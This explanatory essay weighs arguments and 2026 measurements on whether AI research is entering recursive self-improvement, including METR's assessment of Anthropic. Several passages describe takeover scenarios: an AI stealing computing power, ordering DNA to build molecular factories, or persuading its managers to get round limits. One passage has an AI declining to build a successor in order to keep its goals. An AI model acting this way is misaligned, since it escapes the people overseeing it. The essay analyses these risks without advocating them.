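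Seed-AI reasoning applies to neural networks on the question of whether AI could improve its own improver, but it is much less reliable for predicting speed. Forty rounds of improvement take 40 minutes if each round is a minute of editing and testing, but ten years if each round requires training a large model for three months. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, but a better large model still has to be trained.

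A new network might also end up with different goals from the one that trained it. A seed AI could try to preserve its goals while replacing another part, such as its memory, but a network that trains a successor from scratch has no such simple option. If it cares about its goals, it may have a reason not to build the successor.

Current models may also lack something that a good improver needs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that these models are missing basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030, so this is an objection to the idea that existing models are enough, not to the first premise itself.

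### Do gains get harder?

The AI researcher François Chollet attacked the second premise in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that recursively self-improving systems already exist, including science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He also argued that most of a person's problem-solving ability comes from civilisation, not the brain, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

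Yudkowsky replied the same year. A standard answer to the point about civilisation, which he has often used, is that chimpanzees don't build civilisations and can't run one however much humans teach them, so the difference must come from the brain. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had already responded to the comparison with science. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms their brains use. Scientific progress therefore shows what happens when knowledge improves but the minds using it stay the same, whereas an AI could improve both.

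This is a good reason not to treat the history of science as a test of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that better minds would find improvements fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding them.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution apparently didn't need exponentially more effort to produce large gains in intelligence, since it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". One problem is that natural selection may have begun to favour intelligence more strongly in our ancestors, which would hide a rise in difficulty. Another is that we are looking at the one lineage we know succeeded. The comparison is some evidence that there was no barrier just below human level, but much weaker evidence about whether there is one above it.

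Yudkowsky also sets out the opposite case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, a linear improvement in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose an AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gets back log₂ w units, which it adds to the work for the next attempt. If w is 1,024, the first return is 10, the second is log₂ 1,034, or 10.014, and the third is almost the same, so reinvesting achieves practically nothing.

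But the result depends on how much more research the AI can do with each extra unit of performance. If each unit doubled the amount of research it could do, that would supply the doubled effort the next unit requires, and the AI could keep improving at a steady pace. So evidence that test scores rise only with the logarithm of computing power, as they often do, isn't enough to show that the loop slows down.

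### Lambert's frictions

Lambert, who works on training language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. For a runaway process, the self-improvement loop has to be closed, each model has to yield bigger improvements than the last, and the loop has to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

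One friction is that agents do well at improving a single number, such as the score in autoresearch, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. A model with a better score may also not be more useful. Lambert says that in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

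Another friction is that extra agents help less and less. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share f of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 90% of AI research can be divided among agents, 10 agents make it 5.3 times as fast, 100 agents 9.2 times, and 10,000 agents just under 10 times. Lambert's example is a researcher who gains a lot from directing three or four agents at once. Some people could use 30 or 40, but hardly anybody could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

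That limit would disappear if an AI could choose the tasks as well as the researcher does. Lambert replies that AI managers will run into the same problem, since copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas, and everyone has to wait for experiments to finish. This is a strong argument that 10,000 copies of a mediocre model won't cause an explosion, but it is weaker against a model with better ideas, which would need fewer attempts.

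Lambert also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more we understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence was that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence for this, since patents differ greatly in importance and their number depends on the law and business habits as well as on how hard inventing is.

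### The soft-takeoff keyhole

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued more generally that once an AI's improvements feed back into the AI, growth should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion. A takeoff over years would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared hitting it to flying through a keyhole.

We can test this with the growth equation. Suppose capability is initially growing at 100% a year, and we want to know how long it takes to rise a thousandfold.

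| Growth exponent, p | Time for the whole thousandfold rise | Time for the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | 43 years |
| 0.8 | 15 years | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 1.9 years | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 days |

The rise takes between 1 and 15 years for every exponent from 0.8 to 2, because growth starts at a human pace. If growth started a hundred times as fast, the whole rise would take 25 days even with an exponent of 1. So the argument needs a separate reason to expect a very fast start.

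Yudkowsky defended the keyhole argument by saying that human timescales are a tiny part of the possible range, just as comfortable temperatures are rare in the universe. This would be convincing if the timescale were chosen at random. But a commenter on *Hard takeoff* objected that people would do all the early work on the AI, and that it would still depend on the human economy for some time. The loop would therefore grow out of research that people are already doing at their own speed.

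The last column is less reassuring. With an exponent of 1.5, the whole rise takes almost two years, but the last tenfold increase takes only seven weeks. With an exponent of 2, that last increase takes three days.

The exponent could also change as AI improves. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that AI progress might accelerate for a while and then peter out. If the exponent started at 1.5 and fell to 0.5 after the first tenfold rise, early progress would look like the start of an explosion, but no explosion would follow.

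### What sets the pace?

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, to explain why outside delays matter. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows.

In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from atoms that broke up some time after the original split. Without these, k would have been 0.9946, too low for the reaction to grow, so its growth had to wait for them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

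The same distinction applies to AI. An improved scaffold can help with the next improvement immediately, whereas a better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips. The third premise is that the quick improvements are enough to keep the loop growing. Yudkowsky calls an AI that meets this condition "prompt critical".

In his scenario, the AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which then make faster processors. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structures of most proteins accurately by 2020, but no takeoff followed and nobody has built the molecular factories, so predicting structures evidently wasn't the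 only difficult step.

Benthall argues that software improvements can't take an AI very far. On this view, a system that makes predictions can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limits of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no way to choose these except by learning from data.
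- It can get more or better data, but only by interacting with the world.

The last point is the most important, since some facts, such as a new drug's ten-year effects on people, may take years to observe. We can infer little from the other limits, because we don't know how far away they are. Perfect calculation is impossible for most real problems, so there may be enormous room for better approximations.

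*Why AI may not foom* makes a similar argument about efficiency. If a program is 25% efficient, it can double its efficiency only twice, and then it needs better hardware. This is correct, but nobody knows how efficient today's AI software is. If it is 25% efficient, the self-improvement loop will end almost at once, but if it is 0.0001% efficient, about 20 doublings remain.

Naam (2026), a science-fiction writer and futurist, objects more directly in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He argues that keeping up the present pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain that pace. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In terms of Fermi's reactor, k would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement that people paid for would then lead to further improvements worth,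 in total, only 11% to 25% of the original.

If this is right, AI can keep improving quickly as long as spending keeps rising, but the loop would stop soon after the spending stopped. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His estimate also describes the loop as it is now, but the case for a fast takeoff is that k will rise as AI takes over more of the work.

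People also control some of the resources. Lambert points out that managers decide which experiments get computing power, and he doubts that any company would let an AI working entirely alone control billions of dollars' worth.

Yudkowsky's general answer to such limits is that an intelligent system would look for ways round them. Fermi controlled his reactor with a rod that absorbed neutrons, and the uranium didn't try to push the rod out. An AI that is short of chips might write software that needs fewer, or persuade its managers to buy more. This is a good reply to objections about money, management and the supply of chips, but a weaker one to delays that any route would involve. Ord shows that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, which it can't do if each generation requires a month-long experiment.

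### Does the loop close abruptly?

Hanson mostly objected to a different part of Yudkowsky's picture, the claim that a single AI will pull ahead of everyone else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual AI revolution, like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent things that others build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. On this view, AI will progress mainly through contributions from the whole economy, because no single system does more than a tiny fraction of the world's research.

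This is gradual only by comparison. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year. People would have some chance to react to each change, but little time.

Christiano made the best-known argument against an abrupt start in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is very good at it. AI will make research 10% faster, and then twice as fast, before it makes research ten times as fast. Companies will use the mediocre systems because they are useful, so an excellent one will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already sped up.

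One reply is that intelligence may have a threshold. *Hard takeoff* points out that humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which "lightly suggests" that a machine might also become far more powerful when it gets its last missing part. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Once it began to favour the relevant abilities, progress was fast because easy improvements were still available. But AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

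Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the abrupt version in *Brain in a box in a basement* (2025). He doesn't expect language models to lead to superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a different and fairly simple learning algorithm, like the one the human cortex seems to use. People have the same kind of brain as prehistoric hunters but have learned to build nuclear reactors, so one general learning method can apparently achieve a great deal. The new algorithm would seem unimpressive while researchers were getting it to work, but would then need little further research to become superintelligent.

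If Byrnes is right, we would learn little about how the takeoff will go from years of partial automation by language models. A mediocre version of the new algorithm would still come before the good one, as Christiano's argument requires. But if the mediocre version were worse than existing language models, nobody would have much use for it, so it wouldn't change the world or serve as a warning. The jump also wouldn't depend on recursion, since human researchers could produce it.

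This scenario depends on two uncertain claims: that such an algorithm exists, and that language models won't become capable enough to find it first or make it unnecessary. The brain is reasonable evidence for the first claim, although nobody knows how much of what it does comes from a simple algorithm and how much from details that evolution added. Every research task that language models take over is some evidence against the second.

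*Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on this debate, suggests that if a seed AI suddenly appeared in today's world, even Christiano would expect a single system to take the lead quickly. The disagreement is then partly about what else will exist when a seed AI appears, because it would have much less of an advantage among many nearly equal systems.

The years of partial automation that Christiano describes could still end in a fast takeoff. Suppose that AI does its share of research tasks almost instantly, people do the rest, and AI's share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year. After five years, research is twice as fast. After nine years, AI does 90% of the tasks and research is ten times as fast. Eleven months later, AI does 99% and research is a hundred times as fast, so most of the speedup comes within the last year.

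Christiano's recent forecasts are consistent with this. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The fourth premise is therefore less important than it seems. Without it, society gets a warning, but the warning helps only if people recognise it and act before the final stage.

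### "The loop is easy to build"

Both sides cite small programs. One argument starts with how easy they are to build. Someone with no software training can now use a coding agent to build, in a weekend, a program that writes a short story, criticises it, rewrites its own instructions and starts again. Toy versions often become serious ones sooner than people expect, the argument goes, so serious recursive self-improvement is probably close.

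This inference fails because writing the loop was not what held people back. A programmer in the 1970s could have written a program that generates programs, tests them and randomly changes the best ones, and could have set it to work on itself. EURISKO did something much more sophisticated by the early 1980s. If an easy loop meant that a serious one would soon follow, we would have had a serious one decades ago.

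The story-writing program also changes only its writing instructions. It criticises stories and revises the instructions the same way each time, so its improvement is iterative. Because a language model does the criticising, the stories might become better only by that model's standards. The builder could check this by asking people to compare early and late stories without telling them which were which.

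A better version of the argument starts from the language model. The loop from the 1970s was useless because random changes rarely improve a program, whereas a language model often makes sensible changes. STOP's code improved programs with GPT-4 but on average made them worse with GPT-3.5. If stronger models reliably made the same simple loop work, then the missing part would be the model, which companies are already improving for other reasons. Even then, we would need evidence that the gains build on one another and that AI research as a whole can be scored the way short programs can.

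### "Small loops stall, so large ones will"

The opposite argument is that all the small programs have stopped improving or slowed down, so large AI systems will too. This works only if whatever stopped the small programs would also stop the large ones, and the causes differ:

| Small program | Likely reason it stopped or slowed | Would this apply to AI doing AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-applied compiler | It has to preserve what a program does | No |
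| EURISKO | It knew too little, or couldn't represent what it found | Much less, since language models start with a great deal of knowledge |
| STOP | The language model was frozen, and the easy changes came first | The model would no longer be frozen, but easy changes would still come first |
| Autoresearch | The data and time limit were fixed, and the easy changes came first | Partly, since computing power and data are limited at any size |

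The only cause of stalling that clearly carries over is that easy improvements tend to come first. How much that matters depends on whether the system improves faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is the subject of the second premise. The stalled programs are not enough to settle this, because most of them couldn't improve the part of themselves that generated ideas.

Fermi's reactor shows why a series of stalls can be misleading. As his team pulled out the control rod in six-inch steps, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the count kept rising until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky warns that uranium isn't intelligent and that he isn't claiming an intelligence explosion would resemble a reactor, but the example is enough to show that past stalls don't guarantee another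 one.

Loops that stall are still informative if we compare how far they get. When each unit of improvement leads to k more units and k is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − k) times the original. That is 2 times if k is 0.5, 10 times if k is 0.9 and 100 times if k is 0.99. Researchers could therefore run the same self-improving program with increasingly strong language models, on tasks without a low maximum score, and divide the total gain for each model by its gain from the first round. If this ratio stayed near 1.2, that would be some reason to expect larger loops to stall too. If it rose from 1.2 to 2 and then to 5, the next loop might not stall, even though all the earlier ones had.

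## Measurements from AI development

Researchers have tried to measure the feedback loop in AI development in two ways. One is to estimate each part of the loop and calculate whether the whole is strong enough to make progress accelerate. The other is to check whether progress at AI companies has sped up.

### Estimating the research return

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the need to run experiments didn't hold them back, progress would speed up if the research return, r, were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

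Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples every year, so that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier. Their measure of research effort combines human researchers, experiments and AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They therefore assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1.

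They list other estimates of software progress too. Here is what each would imply if research effort tripled every year:

| Estimate of yearly software progress | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (the whole process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (the whole process) | 2.1 |

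Researchers estimate software progress indirectly, usually as the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain, but companies have published little about the computation they have used since 2024. Research effort is also uncertain. If it only doubled each year, the middle row would give an r of 1.6.

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 is also close to the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier studies, including Eth and Davidson's, found that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. The outcome is much less clear when AI supplies the researchers, partly because researchers need chips.

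### The compute bottleneck

Researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

Suppose every idea takes a day of a researcher's work and then a day of computing. If AI makes the researcher ten times as fast, an idea takes 1.1 days instead of 2, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. However fast the researcher becomes, research can at most double in speed, because each idea still needs a day of computing.

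That example treats labour and computing as poor substitutes. But a better researcher might need fewer experiments, by predicting which ones will fail or by testing ideas on smaller models. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula that allows for some of this:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

With computing held fixed, the two assumptions soon give very different results:

| Research labour | Speed if every idea needs a day of each | Speed by Greenblatt's formula |
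|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 45 |

An explosion driven by software alone is impossible in the middle column, whatever r would otherwise be.

One way to find out which column is closer to the truth is to look at how companies respond when prices change. If chips become cheap compared with salaries and companies shift their spending heavily towards chips, computing probably substitutes well for people. Whitfill and Wu tried this in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies randomly vary the labour and computing they give research teams and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

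Computing could also limit progress in another way, because some improvements only work well in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company can train larger models. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. But this may be because researchers expected to get more chips every year and looked for methods suited to having more. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for and find different methods.

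### A threshold of 15%

In July 2026, two METR staff members published a note on the first version of this work. They discuss bottlenecks in data, computing and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

The full paper puts rough numbers on the loop. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks on one scale. The loop has three links:

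1. Better software raises the index. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
2. A higher index raises research effort, because more capable models do more of the research.
3. More research effort produces better software. With an r of 1, each doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency.

To keep its pace without more people or chips, the loop has to double research effort each time software efficiency doubles. Each point on the index must therefore add about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

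The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points.

At a return of 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort only 1.5-fold. If no effort is duplicated, the next doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would lower the return to about 4% per point. But they also think the return per point has been rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

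The comparison also depends on r. If r is 1.2, the threshold falls to about 13%. If the tenfold estimate of software progress is right, r is 2.1 and the threshold is about 7%, which the loop would already have passed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to look for the acceleration directly, putting in time equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

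METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main evidence in the public version is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
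| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that would have taken about two years took one. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

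*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos model was released, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence. It also warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers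 at both organisations are unsure how to weigh it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

The published index is therefore decent evidence of some acceleration, but the result can range from almost no change to nearly a threefold speed-up depending on the analysis. To accept a figure near 2, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement of material they can't see.

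Anthropic described the speed-up from AI more cautiously in public than in private. Its public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, considered this more likely too high than too low, and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

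The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

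### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The reasoning goes:

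1. Capability depends on both software and training computation. If the two normally contribute equally and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to be four to nine times as productive.
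3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To maintain the new pace for several months, the gain has to keep growing, and by now may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which fits surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and both figures could be wrong in the same direction.

If the twelvefold figure is roughly right, the rise from a fourfold gain tripled research labour. By Greenblatt's formula, with computing fixed, that raises progress about as much as increasing both labour and computing 1.8-fold. At the threshold of 15% a point, such an increase would take about four points on the index. So if Anthropic's models gained fewer than four points between the two reports, the loop would have been above the threshold. Two informal surveys cannot establish this, but Anthropic could test it by asking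 the same questions with every new model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after allowing for its effect on demand for experimental computing. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong reason to buy or reassign more of them. As a rough illustration, if labour and experimental computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in progress in Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

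METR's finding about training computation doesn't answer this objection, because a company can run more experiments without spending more on its final training runs. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, though, and public data on the company's spending on experiments would be better evidence. One could also credit AI if it was the reason for buying the extra chips. But the difference matters for a forecast, because a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until it runs out, and then the loop has to wait for new ones.

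Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest version of the compute bottleneck, in which faster labour makes hardly any difference unless computing also grows faster. He assumes that only the growth of labour has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that the growth of experimental computing accelerated too, the doubling is much weaker evidence of how research would go without that acceleration in computing.

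Davidson thinks a bottleneck could appear somewhat later, even on his own assumption. In the day-and-day example, after all, the first tenfold gain in labour brings most of the possible benefit. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, by the news site Decrypt. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

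In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He was using the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the gains would not be accelerating. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to newer models, since Google DeepMind released several in October and November.

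The interview and the October report are still in some tension, because the report described an above-trend model but didn't attribute its performance to AI research. Updating the company's index to include the newest models would help settle whether anything changed in the following weeks. Until then, the interview is weak evidence of a speed-up, since Kavukcuoglu gave a cause for the gains but no measurement of their pace.

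The October report does not refute METR's either, because the two companies may use AI differently and their indexes may not measure the same abilities. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with some companies having sped up more than others, but differences in how companies test their models could also explain it.

### A faster rate or a rising one

The Epoch index rises in a roughly straight line when computation grows exponentially, and a steeper straight line means faster exponential growth. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep getting steeper without a matching increase in people or chips.

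METR's main figure compares the average pace of two periods, and many paths would give the same average. Here are three, with progress measured in years at the old pace:

| Months after October 2025 | Pace doubles at once and stays there | Pace climbs steadily, from 1 to 3 in the first year | Pace jumps to 3, then falls back to 1 over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
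| 24 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

After a year, all three show two years of progress. During the year they differ by at most half a year of progress, which would be hard to detect because reasonable analyses of the whole year disagree by more than that.

The data so far fit a faster exponential, but they don't settle whether the pace keeps rising. Published estimates of the speed-up have increased. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, estimated it at 1.5 or more, and later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9. But these estimates cover overlapping periods and different sets of models, so the increase doesn't show that the pace itself is rising.

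An earlier acceleration had a cause other than automated research. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Performance on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, continued to improve linearly. In these tasks, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. A new training method can speed up progress for a while without improving the research process that produced it.

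AI research could also produce a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which developing a model involves two necessary processes and AI improves only one. If the two initially cost the same and AI cuts the cost of one by a factor of 100, the total cost falls by almost half. Further improvements to that process then barely reduce the total. Some components may already be close to their ceilings.

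Finally, the speed-up may be limited to tasks whose results are easy to score. A computer can score code optimisation and model training, and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could get much better at such work, which would speed up the loop, while improving more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to judge. They note that recent models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

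Yet even a pace that doubled once and then held steady would be hard to explain without growing help from AI, if ideas are getting harder to find and the company isn't adding people or chips faster than before. By Cotra's third step, a fixed gain in productivity would gradually lose its effect. A steady doubled pace would then mean that the loop was strong enough to offset the rising difficulty, which is close to the strength needed for progress to accelerate.

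### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computation, which combines software and hardware progress, would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%.

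Cotra points out that if each speed-up leads to a larger one, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz considers the measured acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much research its models do. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-complete automation plausible by the end of that year. These projections assume that recent trends continue through the hardest parts of the work. Christiano forecasts a possible AI takeover on a similar timescale, within 6 to 12 months.

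Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, because it is better at the work and improving faster than he had realised. He has changed his mind less about what would happen next. He estimates that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, but says that whether progress would then keep accelerating "still could go either way". He describes himself as less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, appears to be.

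Patel shortened his forecast in November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. That advance is a good reason to expect rapid progress in the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but a weaker reason to expect it in fields where feedback is slow or experts disagree about what counts as success.

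Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil's earlier work as one argument that a shortage of good data could hold AI back. If that is the main obstacle, Anthropic's faster progress on well-specified tasks may not bring full automation much closer, because good data is easiest to produce for those tasks.
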